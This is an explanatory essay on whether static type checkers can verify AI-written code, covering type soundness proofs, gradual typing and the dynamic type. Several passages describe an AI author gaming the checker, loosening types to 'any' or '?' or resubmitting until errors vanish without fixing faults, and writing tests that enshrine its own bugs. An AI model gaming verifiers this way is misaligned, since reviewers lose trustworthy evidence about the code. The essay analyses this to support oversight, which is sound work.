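# Static type checking as a verifier for AI-written code, and the gaps left by gradual typing

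## Type checkers, and the argument for using one to check AI-written code

A static type checker is a program that accepts or rejects source code by fixed typing rules before the code runs. Programmers have long used checkers to catch their own mistakes, such as passing text to a function that does arithmetic. AI systems now write a large share of new software, and people no longer have time to read that code closely, so type checkers might help verify it too. How well they do this depends on what a checker guarantees about the code it accepts, and on how much of a program that guarantee covers.

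### What a type checker does

A type is a class of values together with the operations that make sense on them. A program can multiply numbers and capitalize text, but not the other way round. Most languages have types for numbers, text (called "strings"), and true or false values. They also let programmers build larger types out of these, such as "list of numbers" or "function from a string to a number".

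TypeScript, a language from Microsoft, adds types to JavaScript, the language that web browsers run. Suppose an online shop charges a flat fee of 5 on every order. In TypeScript the function that adds the fee looks like this:

```ts
function addFee(total: number): number {
  return total + 5;
}
```

The first `number` is the type of the input and the second is the type of the result. The checker treats `total` as a number, as declared. Since 5 is also a number and adding two numbers gives a number, the function returns a number, as required. This reasoning doesn't depend on an actual order, so the conclusion holds for any number passed in.

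The checker next examines each call to the function. `addFee(40)` passes, but for `addFee("40")` the checker reports a type mismatch and rejects the program. The quotation marks make `"40"` a string, and no typing rule allows a string where the function requires a number. Programmers make this mistake in practice because a web form delivers whatever the customer typed as text, even digits.

Without the checker, JavaScript would have run `addFee("40")`. JavaScript values have types while the program runs, and what `+` does depends on them. It adds two numbers, but if either side is a string, it turns the other into text and joins the two. So `addFee("40")` returns the text `"405"`, and a customer who owes 45 gets a bill for 405. Python stops with an error when a program tries to add a number to a string. This is run-time checking, in which the language inspects each value when it is used.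 It is precise, but it catches errors late and only in lines that run. A bad call in a refund routine that runs twice a year can stay hidden for months, whereas a static checker flags it the first time anyone checks the code.

Deciding early has a price. Consider this call:

```ts
addFee(Date.now() > 0 ? 40 : "40")
```

`Date.now()` returns the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970, so on any computer whose clock is roughly right, the test is true and the function receives the number 40. The checker still rejects the call because its rules don't determine the test's result. They must allow for both outcomes, and in one of them the function receives a string. More sophisticated rules could handle this case, but any checker for a general-purpose language that always gives an answer and never misses a type error must also reject some harmless programs.

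That is a false rejection, where the verifier (anything that accepts or rejects a piece of work) rejects code that has the property in question. A false acceptance is the opposite error, where the verifier accepts code that lacks the property it is meant to guarantee. If someone writes `total - 5` by mistake, the checker accepts the function, but this is not a false acceptance, because the checker was meant to guarantee that the function returns a number, and it does. Accepting `addFee("40")` would have been a false acceptance.

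For oversight, a false acceptance is worse than a false rejection. After a false rejection, the author rewrites a line and tries again, but nobody follows up on a false acceptance, because the verdict is meant to let people stop looking. False rejections still matter, because users are tempted to find ways around a checker that rejects too much good code.

### Tests, AI judges and type checkers

Suppose an AI system writes the shop's software and makes two mistakes. It writes a minus sign instead of a plus sign in `addFee`, and elsewhere it passes the function a string straight from a web form.

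Tests are the usual first defence. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For example, `addFee(40)` should return 45. This test catches the minus sign but not the problem in the web form, because it never runs that line. Tests check behaviour, which is what people ultimately care about, but only on the inputs someone thought to try. They also depend on someone knowing the right answer. If the same AI system writes the test by looking at its own code, it may record 35 as the expected result, and the test will then pass with the bug and fail once it is fixed. A test can also reject good code, for instance by requiring one wording of an error message when another would do.

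A second AI model can read and assess the code together with the original request. It has a fair chance of noticing the minus sign, since the function's name shows what the code is meant to do, and it may notice the web form if it reads that far. No other automatic method can check for such a broad range of problems. But the model's verdict comes from training rather than from rules anyone can inspect, and it may change from one run to the next. The model may also miss the same errors as the one that wrote the code.

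Some evidence on shared blind spots comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, but because AI reviewers overlap so much, a second one adds less than it seems to. The study looked at papers rather than code, and agreement about what to criticise is only indirect evidence about what both reviewers miss. It is still a reason for caution, particularly when the judge and the author are copies of one model.

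The type checker accepts the minus sign and rejects the web-form call every time it runs with the same settings. It checks the program's text against the declared types, including lines that no test reaches. It has no information about what the program was meant to do. Its false acceptances come from gaps in the rules, code that someone has exempted from checking, or bugs in the checker itself. This kind of verifier is called non-learned because its verdicts come from fixed rules rather than a trained model.

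A type checker does not replace tests or review by a model, and no one seriously proposes that it should. It might add a verdict that depends on neither well-chosen inputs nor a model's judgement.

### Why the question has become practical

According to GitHub's annual *Octoverse* report (2025), TypeScript became the most used language on the site in August 2025, with about 42,000 more contributors than Python. It had gained roughly 1.05 million contributors in a year, a rise of 66%. GitHub attributes this partly to AI-assisted development, which it thinks benefits from stricter types, and partly to popular web frameworks now starting new projects in TypeScript by default. Those defaults would have raised the count even without AI. Python, where type annotations are optional, grew by 48% over the same period, and GitHub notes that other indices may still rank Python and JavaScript higher.

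Anders Hejlsberg, who created TypeScript, argues in GitHub's *TypeScript’s rise in the AI era* (2025) that models write a language better the more of it they have seen, and that they have seen a great deal of TypeScript. This is plausible, but it has nothing to do with types, and it favours JavaScript and Python just as much. His more relevant argument is that an AI asked to translate half a million lines of code may invent things along the way, whereas asking it to write a program that does the translation gives a reliable result. The aim is to "box in" AI work with enough determinism to keep it useful, and a type checker is one way to do that.

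There is decent evidence against the stronger claim that types make AI agents (systems that edit files and run commands on their own) better at their work. Nazarova (2026), in *Type errors cost our coding agents under 1% of their time*, compared results on real software issues in ten languages and found that, at equal difficulty, agents solved about 65% of tasks in both typed and dynamic languages. Agents ran the type checker in only one in ten TypeScript runs, so that comparison is weak evidence about checking itself. Nazarova's firm also ran 104 trials on one application written in Ruby, a dynamic language. Agents using plain Ruby had a solve rate of 58%. Agents told to use one of two added type systems did so and solved 57% to 61%, but spent 20% to 28% of their time on the type tools. Nazarova runs a consultancy that works in Ruby and so has an interest in the answer, though the firm has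 published every run and script.

These results concern whether a type checker helps whoever writes the code. They leave open whether its output helps the reviewer, who has to decide on the finished code and is the one short of time. On GitHub, a proposed change is called a pull request, and someone is supposed to review it before it joins the project. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents opened 110 million that month. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that 87% of agents' pull requests touch several files, compared with 79% of the rest.

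*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm whose technical chief had told them to double their output with AI. They did so in ten months. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

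The share of changes that the firm later reversed stayed flat, so these data show no sign of a collapse in quality, but reversals are a coarse measure and the data come from one firm with no randomised comparison. There is clearer evidence that AI models now check much of what AI models write. GitHub reports that more than one in five code reviews across its site involve an agent.

### The argument in four premises

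The case for giving a type checker some of this work can be put as follows.

1. **Soundness.** If the checker accepts a program, the program has a certain stated property.
2. **Coverage.** The guarantee extends to the whole program.
3. **Independence.** The verdict does not depend on who or what wrote the code.
4. **Relevance.** The property is one that matters for oversight.

Conclusion: acceptance by the checker gives people a reason to rely on AI-written code that does not itself rest on trusting an AI.

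Soundness is a claim about every program the checker could accept, so one accepted program that violates the property when run is enough to refute it. For `addFee`, the property is that whenever the function returns, it returns a number. The checker can accept a program that violates the property because its rules are faulty, sometimes by the designers' choice, since strict rules reject more good code. It can also do so because it has bugs and misapplies its rules. Researchers have proved soundness theorems for some languages, but these proofs cover the rules on paper, not the checker's code.

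Coverage can fail even when the rules are sound for the code they apply to. TypeScript and Python both use gradual typing, which lets a program mix typed and untyped code by using a dynamic type to mark code the checker does not check. If the order's total arrives from another company's server and the programmer gives it the dynamic type, the checker accepts the call to `addFee` whatever the server sends. The customer can still get a bill for 405, even though every line of `addFee` has been checked. This premise is therefore false if unchecked values can reach checked code by any route with nothing to stop them.

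The third premise, independence, looks the safest because a checker's verdict doesn't depend on the author's name, comments or confidence, but it does depend on things the author can control. Whoever writes the code usually writes the type declarations too, and may be able to change the checker's settings. Faced with the rejected call, an agent can convert the customer's text into a number, which repairs the fault, or give the function's input the dynamic type, which only removes the error message. It can also keep revising and resubmitting its code until it passes. This would be harmless if false acceptances were impossible. But if they are merely rare in code that people write, they may be much more common in code from an author that keeps revising until the errors stop. If so, acceptance is weaker evidence when an AI system has worked to obtain it, and the independence premise is false.

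Relevance fails if the faults that people most need to catch are well-typed. The minus sign in `addFee` is one such fault. Another is a line that sends a customer's address to a stranger, provided the address is a string and the sending function takes strings. GitHub is enthusiastic about typed languages, but it warns in *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* that code can pass its type checks and still get the business logic wrong, and it advises against using types as the main sign of correctness. The premise could also fail if competent agents hardly ever made type errors, because ruling those errors out would then change little. Nazarova's finding that type errors took under 1% of agents' time is only weak evidence that they are rare, because an error that a tool catches in seconds takes little time however often it occurs. How much the guarantee excludes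 also depends on the types themselves. `number` excludes very little, while a type that kept euros apart from cents would exclude a mistake that costs real money.

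## Type soundness: what acceptance by a checker proves

The first premise, soundness, rests on a theorem. If a language is type-sound and its checker accepts a program, running the program produces a value of the program's stated type, stops with an error from an allowed list, or runs forever. The proof compares two sets of rules, one for assigning types to programs and one for running them. Textbooks usually start with the simply typed lambda calculus, which has little besides functions but can still express `addFee`.

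### The typing rules

*Type-Safety Proof* (Tatlock, 2016) gives rules for constants, variables, functions and application (calling a function). `addFee` also needs a rule for addition, which is in Robert Harper's textbook chapter *Type Safety* (2016).

In the usual notation, `e : τ` means the expression e has type τ, and `σ → τ` is the type of functions that take a σ and return a τ. `λx:σ. e` is a function that takes an input x of type σ and returns e. Writing a function in front of an argument calls it. So `addFee` is `λt:num. t + 5`, and `addFee(40)` is `(λt:num. t + 5) 40`. The context Γ lists the types of the variables in use, and `Γ ⊢ e : τ` means the rules give e the type τ when the variables have those types.

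| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | `Γ ⊢ 40 : num` and `Γ ⊢ "40" : str` | A number has type `num` and a piece of text has type `str`, whatever the context. |
| Variable | `Γ ⊢ x : τ` if Γ contains `x : τ` | A variable has the type that the context lists for it. |
| Function | If `Γ, x:σ ⊢ e : τ`, then `Γ ⊢ λx:σ. e : σ → τ` | If the result has type τ on the assumption that the input has type σ, the function goes from σ to τ. |
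| Application | If `Γ ⊢ f : σ → τ` and `Γ ⊢ a : σ`, then `Γ ⊢ f a : τ` | If the argument has the function's input type, the call has the function's result type. |
| Addition | If `Γ ⊢ a : num` and `Γ ⊢ b : num`, then `Γ ⊢ a + b : num` | Adding two numbers gives a number. |

The checker accepts a program if it can chain these rules into a derivation that ends with a type for the whole program. For the call with 40 it can:

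1. `t:num ⊢ t : num` (variable)
2. `t:num ⊢ 5 : num` (constant)
3. `t:num ⊢ t + 5 : num` (addition, from lines 1 and 2)
4. `⊢ λt:num. t + 5 : num → num` (function, from line 3)
5. `⊢ 40 : num` (constant)
6. `⊢ (λt:num. t + 5) 40 : num` (application, from lines 4 and 5)

Replacing `40` with `"40"` changes line 5 to `⊢ "40" : str`. Line 6 then no longer follows, because the application rule requires the argument to have the function's input type, which the programmer's declaration fixes as `num`. No other rule gives a type to a call, so there is no derivation and the checker rejects the program.

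### Progress and preservation

Running a program in this calculus means rewriting it one step at a time until only a value is left, which can be a number, a piece of text or a function. Calling a function puts the argument in place of the input variable, so `(λt:num. t + 5) 40` becomes `40 + 5`. Adding two numbers replaces them with their sum. If some part of a call or an addition isn't a value yet, the program works on that part first. An expression is stuck if it isn't a value and no step applies to it. For example, `"40" + 5` is stuck because the calculus has no step for adding text to a number. (JavaScript does have one, which is how the customer got a bill for 405.)

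Soundness follows from two lemmas about expressions with no undefined variables:

- Progress: if `⊢ e : τ`, then e is a value or e can take a step.
- Preservation: if `⊢ e : τ` and e steps to e′, then `⊢ e′ : τ`.

If the checker accepts a program with type `num`, then by progress the program is a value or can take a step. If it takes a step, then by preservation the new expression also has type `num`, so progress applies again. The same argument works after any number of steps. The program therefore never gets stuck, and if it reaches a value, that value has type `num`. Both lemmas are needed, because progress alone covers only the first step, and preservation alone would allow a program to keep its type and still get stuck.

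Here is a run in which the customer has two items in the basket:

```
(λt:num. t + 5) (30 + 10)
(λt:num. t + 5) 40
40 + 5
45
```

The first line has type `num` by the derivation above, with the addition rule giving the type of `30 + 10`. It isn't a value, so by progress it can take a step, which computes the argument. This step replaces one expression of type `num` with another, so the call still has type `num`.

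The next step substitutes 40 for `t`. Preservation here follows from a substitution lemma: if an expression has type τ assuming x has type σ, it still has type τ after a value of type σ replaces x. In line 3 of the derivation, `t + 5` has type `num` assuming `t` is a number. Since 40 is a number, `40 + 5` also has type `num`.

The last step in proving progress depends on knowing what the values of each type look like, which Harper and Tatlock call canonical forms. The only values of type `num` are numbers, so both sides of the addition are numbers and evaluation can add them. The proof for calls uses the fact that every value with a function type is a function.

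The rejected program also takes a first step, from `(λt:num. t + 5) "40"` to `"40" + 5`, and then gets stuck. The substitution lemma doesn't cover that step because `"40"` isn't a `num`.

An earlier proof, in Milner's *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978), assigned each program a mathematical value, with a special value called "wrong" for run-time failures. In Milner's small language, the only failures were using something other than true or false as a condition and calling something that isn't a function. Milner proved that the value of a well-typed program has the program's type. Since "wrong" has no type, a well-typed program can't produce either failure.

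Researchers found this method hard to extend to features such as memory that changes as a program runs. *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness* (Wright and Felleisen, 1994) instead used step-by-step rewriting, which extended easily to such memory and to exceptions. *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (Timany, Krebbers and colleagues, 2024) credits Harper with simplifying the proof into progress and preservation.

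### What the theorem leaves open

An accepted program may never finish. In the small calculus all accepted programs do finish, because the usual trick for making a loop, applying a function to itself, has no type. Practical languages have loops and recursion built in, so their checkers accept functions like this:

```ts
function wait(): number {
  while (true) {}
}
```

`wait` never returns anything other than a number, because it never returns. Progress and preservation hold at every step of the loop.

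An accepted program may also stop with an error. If the calculus gains division with the obvious typing rule, `3 / 0` has type `num` because both sides are numbers. But division by zero has no result, so the expression is stuck and progress is false. Harper describes two repairs. The type system can require proof that every divisor is non-zero, which tends to rule out too many programs, or the language can check the divisor at run time and stop with an error if it is zero. Most languages check at run time. Progress then means that a well-typed expression is a value, can take a step, or has run into an allowed error. The same repair works for reading the eighth item of a three-item array.

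An *allowed* error is one that the designers put on the list of outcomes the theorem permits. It can still do harm, since an unexpected division by zero can take a shop offline. *Safety and Soundness*, a chapter from a Brown University textbook, argues that soundness with such a list is a stronger result than it looks, because a sound language provably never raises an error that is missing from the list. That is right, but it makes the length of the list important. A checker that accepted every program and predicted only "some value" would be sound for any language that catches all misuse at run time, provided the list included every run-time type error. A reviewer therefore learns little from the claim that a language is sound without also knowing the list and the types.

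The theorem also doesn't establish whether the result is the intended one. With the minus sign in `addFee`, the derivation has the same shape and the run still produces a number, 35.

### Why sound checkers reject harmless programs

A checker is sound with respect to some fault if it never accepts a program that can commit that fault. It is complete if it never rejects a program that can't. In other words, soundness rules out false acceptances and completeness rules out false rejections. The University of Washington's *Static vs. Dynamic Typing* (2026), a lecture for programming students, gives several harmless programs that OCaml, a typed functional language, rejects. This is one:

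```ocaml
if true then 0 else 4 / "hi"
```

The program always returns 0. The division by text never runs, but the typing rule for `if` requires both branches to have a type, and `4 / "hi"` has none.

A designer could add a special rule for conditions that are literally `true`, but it would not cover the condition `x <= abs x` in another of the lecture's examples. That condition holds for every integer x. A checker would need some arithmetic to prove that, and other conditions would need harder mathematics.

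A checker for a general-purpose language can't be sound, complete and certain to finish. Suppose a checker always gave an answer and rejected exactly the programs that would divide by text when run. Take any program p that contains no such division, and add the line `4 / "hi"` after it. The combined program divides by text if p finishes and never reaches that line if p runs forever, so the checker's verdict would show whether p finishes. Deciding this for every program is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Designers who want people to rely on a checker's acceptances usually give up completeness.

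When a checker rejects a correct program, the programmer usually has to rewrite it. For example, Milner's rules reject a function that takes another function, such as list reversal, and applies it to both a list of numbers and a list of words, but they accept a version with list reversal written into it. Ramsay and Walpole (2023), in *Ill-Typed Programs Don't Evaluate*, note that programmers mostly know their checker well enough to predict such rejections or work around them quickly. They expect false rejections to be a bigger problem in type systems that verify more ambitious properties, because the rules are more complex and the tools depend on guesswork to find proofs.

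### What a rejection is evidence of

An ordinary rejection means that the program has no derivation, which doesn't prove that it will fail. In *Dynamic Witnesses for Static Type Errors*, Seidel, Jhala and Weimer (2016) tested how often rejected programs can be made to fail, using 4,509 programs by 46 students that OCaml had rejected for type errors. Their tool ran the function that OCaml had flagged, choosing each input only when the code forced a choice, and searched for a way to make it fail. It found one for about 85% of the programs. Most of these failures were type errors, and a few were undefined names or endless recursion.

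The researchers then sorted the remaining programs, partly by checking a sample of 50 by hand. They estimate that in 4% of all the programs the type error was unreachable, either for any input or for the inputs the student had used. One student wrote a correct function that looks up a key in a list and returns a default value if the key is missing. The list held text and the student's default was an empty list, so OCaml rejected the call. But the key was in the list, so the default was never returned. In other cases the search had missed a real fault, or the function was safe to run but very hard to use.

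For these students, a rejection was strong evidence of a fault, but the 85% may not carry over to AI agents. Beginners make many real type errors. A more skilled author makes fewer but still writes some sound code that the checker rejects, so a larger share of the rejections would probably be false. The study also counted a function as faulty if any suitable input broke it, even if the program never supplied that input. A team that ranks AI models by how often a checker rejects their code is therefore partly measuring how conventional the code is.

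Some type systems can prove that a program has a fault. Ramsay and Walpole use a function type, "A only to B", for functions that return a B only if they receive an A. If a function has this type and its argument isn't an A, the call can't return a B. Their example applies a function to every item of an empty list, then takes the first item of the result. Mainstream functional checkers typically accept this program, although it fails. Ramsay and Walpole's system proves that it either fails or runs forever. *A Logical Interpretation of Two-Sided Type Systems* (2026) treats such a proof as a certificate that the program is defective, and describes later work that certifies defects in Erlang-style textbook programs. With a checker of this kind, a reviewer could tell code with a proven fault from code that merely lacks a proof of safety. TypeScript's and Python's checkers don't make that distinction.

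### Soundness, memory safety and correctness

A program is memory-safe if it only reads and writes memory that belongs to the data it is using. Plain JavaScript's `addFee("40")` is memory-safe, since it builds a new piece of text and touches nothing else, but its result isn't the number that the TypeScript version declares. This C program has the opposite problem:

```c
int prices[3] = {10, 20, 30};
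int total = prices[7];
```

C's typing rules accept `prices[7]`, because `prices` is an array of integers and 7 is an integer. But the array has only three items, and C doesn't check the position at run time, so the program may read whatever lies beyond the end. *Safety and Soundness* lists C and C++ as typed but unsafe, and Python and Racket as safe without static types. According to the University of Washington lecture, one such bug in a 50-million-line operating system can leave an entire computer vulnerable.

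A language with a soundness proof may still fail to protect a program's data. Timany and colleagues invent an instruction called `gremlin`, which either does nothing or picks some place in memory that holds an integer and sets it to 0. Adding `gremlin` to a sound language keeps it sound, because the instruction only replaces one integer with another. But `gremlin` can reset a counter that another part of the program keeps private, which breaks any code that relies on the counter only going up. Timany and colleagues compare it to reflection in Java, which lets code change the private data of other objects. Programmers had no way to limit this before Java 9.

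Correctness means doing what the specification requires. The University of Washington lecture has a function for raising x to the power y with a plus sign where the multiplication should be. In TypeScript it would be:

```ts
function power(x: number, y: number): number {
  return y === 0 ? 1 : x + power(x, y - 1);
}
```

A type checker will accept a `power` function that returns 7 for `power(2, 3)` instead of 8 if every part of the function has the right type. A program can also be correct but ill-typed. For example, `if true then 0 else 4 / "hi"` always returns 0, so it is correct if the specification asks for 0.

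### Every part must have a type

Progress and preservation apply to expressions that have a typing derivation, which needs a type for every part of the program. Timany and colleagues stress that the classical theorem therefore covers only programs that are entirely well-typed. Most "safe" languages offer escapes, such as `Obj.magic` in OCaml, which converts a value to any type without a check, and `unsafe` blocks in Rust. Programs that use them fall outside the theorem. Greenman and colleagues (2023) note in *Typed–Untyped Interactions* that the soundness proof for Flow, a type checker for JavaScript, also assumes all the code has static types, although Flow is designed to mix typed code with untyped JavaScript.

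Timany and colleagues recommend proving a stronger theorem, semantic soundness. It lets someone prove separately that an unchecked part behaves as its type requires, then combine that part safely with checked code. Researchers have produced machine-checked proofs of this kind for a significant subset of Rust. But no algorithm can decide in general whether code behaves as its type requires, so each unchecked part may need its own proof.

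Without such a proof, a single unchecked part can undermine the code around it. The derivation for `addFee` assumed that `t` is a number, and only the check on the call, in lines 5 and 6, justified that assumption. If the call is in unchecked code, nothing justifies it. The running program may not catch the mistake either, because soundness is the usual reason for omitting run-time checks. Milner counted this omission as a benefit, since a compiler can produce faster code if values don't have to carry their types. In a partly typed program, omitting the checks can leave `addFee` with no protection against a string.

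## The dynamic type: how unchecked code passes a gradual type checker

A gradual type checker treats the dynamic type as compatible with every other type so that typed and untyped code can mix. Programmers can then add types to old code a little at a time, but an author can also get a faulty program accepted by removing types instead of fixing the fault.

### Where gradual typing came from

In 2006, two pairs of researchers proposed ways to mix typed and untyped code. *Interlanguage Migration* (Tobin-Hochstadt and Felleisen, 2006) describes a programmer who writes a small budgeting program in a dynamic language. Friends start using it, and eventually it manages $50 million. The company that buys it wants assurance that the key portions are safe, so it rewrites everything in C++. Tobin-Hochstadt and Felleisen wanted to let programmers add types one module at a time instead. In their design,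 each module is either typed or untyped, with run-time checks at the boundaries between the two kinds.

In *Migratory Typing*, Tobin-Hochstadt, Felleisen and colleagues recall having to maintain 500,000 lines of untyped code in Racket, a dynamic language. Before each change to an old component, they had to work out what kinds of values its original author had in mind.

*Gradual Typing for Functional Languages* (Siek and Taha, 2006) coined the term "gradual typing" for a finer-grained design that lets the programmer choose, for each function input, whether to declare a type. A few languages, including Visual Basic .NET, already allowed something similar. The paper supplied a theory in which a fully annotated program gets the same static checking as in an ordinary typed language.

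### The calculus and the consistency relation

Their calculus is the simply typed lambda calculus with one extra type, the dynamic type `?`. A function without a declared input type, `λx. e`, is shorthand for `λx:?. e`. The typing rules for constants, variables and functions stay the same. The ordinary rule for application requires the argument's type to equal the function's input type, but the gradual rule only requires the two types to be consistent, written `σ ~ τ`.

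Siek, Vitousek and colleagues (2015), in *Refined Criteria for Gradual Typing*, give these rules for consistency, with `int` as the type of whole numbers and `bool` as the type of true and false:

- `? ~ τ` and `τ ~ ?` for every type τ.
- `int ~ int` and `bool ~ bool`.
- `σ₁ → σ₂ ~ τ₁ → τ₂` if `σ₁ ~ τ₁` and `σ₂ ~ τ₂`.

Two types are consistent if they agree wherever both are known. For example, `? → int` is consistent with `int → int` but not with `int → bool`, because the result types differ.

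The application rule is:

- If `Γ ⊢ f : σ → τ` and `Γ ⊢ a : σ′` and `σ′ ~ σ`, then `Γ ⊢ f a : τ`.
- If f has type `?`, the rule treats that type as `? → ?`, so the call may take any argument and its result has type `?`.

In a program without `?`, consistency is the same as equality. Siek and Taha proved that, for these programs, their checker accepts exactly the ones that the simply typed checker accepts.

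Consistency is symmetric, so if `σ ~ τ`, then `τ ~ σ`. It isn't transitive, since `int ~ ?` and `? ~ bool` both hold but `int ~ bool` doesn't. If it were transitive, any two types would be consistent through `?`, and the checker would accept any argument to any function.

An earlier design, Thatte's quasi-static typing, ran into this problem. It treated the dynamic type as a supertype of all others and allowed implicit conversions up to it, as well as back down when a function needed a particular type. A boolean could therefore be converted to the dynamic type and then to a number. Thatte added a second pass to catch conversions that could never succeed, but Siek and Taha found that the typing rules still let a program pass a boolean to a function that needs a number, because the function itself could be converted to the dynamic type and then to a function that takes anything. Consistency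 prevents this because the checker can't chain two uses of consistency without an expression of type `?` in between.

### How a boolean reaches an integer parameter

With such an expression in between, a mismatch can still pass. The checker rejects `(λy:int. y) true`, because the function needs an `int` and `true` is a `bool`. But it accepts this program:

```
(λy:int. y) ((λx:?. x) true)
```

The inner function returns its input unchanged, so the outer function still gets `true`. The check goes as follows:

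1. `x:? ⊢ x : ?` (variable)
2. `⊢ λx:?. x : ? → ?` (function, from line 1)
3. `⊢ true : bool` (constant)
4. `bool ~ ?` (consistency)
5. `⊢ (λx:?. x) true : ?` (application, from lines 2, 3 and 4)
6. `y:int ⊢ y : int` (variable)
7. `⊢ λy:int. y : int → int` (function, from line 6)
8. `? ~ int` (consistency)
9. `⊢ (λy:int. y) ((λx:?. x) true) : int` (application, from lines 5, 7 and 8)

Line 3 shows that the argument is a boolean, but the type in line 5 no longer includes that information. By line 8 the checker compares `?` with `int`, and it never compares `bool` with `int`. The online shop's `"40"` can reach `addFee` in the same way.

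In Siek and Taha's calculus, a run-time check stops the program before `y` receives `true`. Their soundness theorem allows this error, so accepting the program doesn't contradict it. The program never produces an integer, though a reviewer who reads `y:int` and the final type `int` might expect one.

### Precision and the static gradual guarantee

The example passes because one annotation is less precise than it could be. Siek and colleagues write `σ ⊑ τ` when σ is at least as precise as τ. (They apologise in a footnote for putting the more precise type on the left.) The rules are:

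- `τ ⊑ ?` for every type τ.
- `int ⊑ int` and `bool ⊑ bool`.
- `σ₁ → σ₂ ⊑ τ₁ → τ₂` if `σ₁ ⊑ τ₁` and `σ₂ ⊑ τ₂`.

So `int → int ⊑ ? → int ⊑ ? → ? ⊑ ?`. For programs, `e ⊑ e′` means e and e′ are the same apart from their annotations, and each annotation in e is at least as precise as its counterpart in e′.

The static half of the gradual guarantee is a theorem about such pairs. If `e ⊑ e′` and `⊢ e : τ`, then `⊢ e′ : τ′` for some τ′ with `τ ⊑ τ′`. In other words, making annotations less precise never turns an accepted program into a rejected one. (The other half concerns what happens when the programs run.)

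The proof goes through the typing rules one at a time. The main case is application, which requires two types to be consistent. Replacing part of a type with `?` cannot create a conflict, so consistent types stay consistent. If the function's entire type becomes `?`, the rule accepts any argument.

The table shows the checker's verdict on every version of the example with `int`, `bool` or `?` as the two annotations:

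| | `y:int` | `y:bool` | `y:?` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x:int` | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| `x:bool` | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| `x:?` | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Replacing an annotation with `?` moves the program to the bottom row or the right-hand column, which can turn "rejects" into "accepts" but never the reverse. Suppose the author has written `x:bool` and `y:int`, and the checker rejects the program. If the outer function needs an integer, the correct fix is to pass it one. Changing `bool` to `?` also removes the error, and because `y:int` stays in place, the outer function looks as well typed as before.

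Designers have to prove the guarantee separately for each language, and it sometimes fails. Siek and colleagues point out that it fails for the version of Siek and Taha's calculus with changeable memory cells, because a cell known to hold an integer isn't consistent with a cell whose contents have type `?`. The checker accepts one of their programs with precise types throughout, rejects it when one annotation becomes "cell holding `?`", and accepts it again when both annotations are plain `?`. *A Gradual Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar failure in the conference version of a calculus for programs that make random choices, and repairs it by changing the definitions of consistency and precision.

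Python's official typing specification, *Type system concepts*, treats the guarantee as a useful guideline, not a strict requirement. Exceptions to the guarantee can prevent an author from loosening a type in a particular way, but they don't necessarily prevent the author from replacing it with `?`, as the memory-cell example shows.

### Every untyped program has an accepted form

The static guarantee starts from a program the checker already accepts, while the embedding theorem applies to any program in the untyped lambda calculus once its constants are cast to `?`. A cast converts a value from one type to another, and here applying `(λx:?. x)` to a constant casts it to `?`. Siek and colleagues state that the gradual checker accepts the resulting program, and that it runs just as the untyped program would.

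Siek and Taha had already given a simple translation that replaces every call `f a` with `((λx. x) f) a`. The added function gives `f` the type `?`, and the application rule lets a function of type `?` take any argument. Calls are the only place in this calculus where types can clash, so the checker accepts the translated code.

The casts are necessary because removing annotations isn't always enough. For example, the built-in function `inc` adds one to a number and has type `int → int`. The program `inc true` has no annotations to remove, but the checker still rejects it because `bool` isn't consistent with `int`. Siek and Taha discuss a similar program that applies such a function to a piece of text. It counts as untyped because it has no annotations, and also as fully typed because it has no function inputs that lack one. A checker can't both accept every untyped program and catch every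 type error in fully typed ones, and Siek and Taha chose to reject this program.

Even with every annotation set to `?`, the checker still rejects misuses that are visible from the types of constants. Examples are `inc true` and `3 true`, which calls a number as if it were a function. Each remains rejected until someone casts a constant to `?`. For `inc true`, casting either constant is enough, so the checker accepts both `((λx:?. x) inc) true` and `inc ((λx:?. x) true)`. In a practical language, literal values and built-in operations play a similar role to these constants, so an author who only deletes type declarations may still face some errors.

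### What acceptance proves if the author only wants acceptance

Suppose a reviewer relies on a gradual checker, and the author only wants the program accepted. The author can replace every annotation with `?` and cast the constants. By the embedding theorem, the checker accepts the result. The author can do this without finding the fault or understanding the error message, and the fault stays in the program.

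This removes the value of acceptance as evidence. A verdict changes the odds that a program is free of type faults by this factor:

```
P(accepted | no type fault) / P(accepted | type fault)
```

If the author always keeps changing the code until the checker accepts it, the probability of acceptance is 1 whether or not the code has type faults. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the reviewer learns nothing about type faults from the acceptance. When every type in a program has been loosened, the checker is little more useful than one that accepts every program and predicts only "some value".

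Real authors usually have other aims, and few would remove every type from a program. But they can loosen types one error at a time because, under the static guarantee, code that already passed still passes after each change. A proper repair can be harder, since correcting a function's declared type may cause new errors wherever other code calls it. An author that keeps revising until the errors stop can therefore easily finish without repairing anything.

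Acceptance means little, then, without a measure of how much of the program has precise types. Research on tools that add types to existing code shows that error counts alone can be misleading. In *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?*, Yee and Guha (2023) used three early machine-learning models to add types to 513 JavaScript packages. They counted the files that passed without errors, then counted the trivial annotations in those files, such as `any`, TypeScript's dynamic type, and `Function`, which covers all functions. For packages that already had human-written types, they also measured how often the models' types matched.

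| Model | Files without errors | Trivial annotations in those files | Match with human-written types |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder | 69% | about 40% | 27% |
| DeepTyper | 43% | about 60% | 32% |
| LambdaNet | 25% | about 25% | 42% |

The model with the most accepted files matched the human-written types least often, and the one with the fewest matched them most often. These models are now old, and the comparison isn't entirely fair, since InCoder added types only to function inputs. It still shows that ranking tools by acceptance can give the opposite order from ranking them by accuracy.

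One of their cases closely resembles the boolean example. LambdaNet declared an input as a number, although the rest of the package passes text to it. TypeScript accepted the code because LambdaNet had also given the whole function the type `Function`, which allows any arguments.

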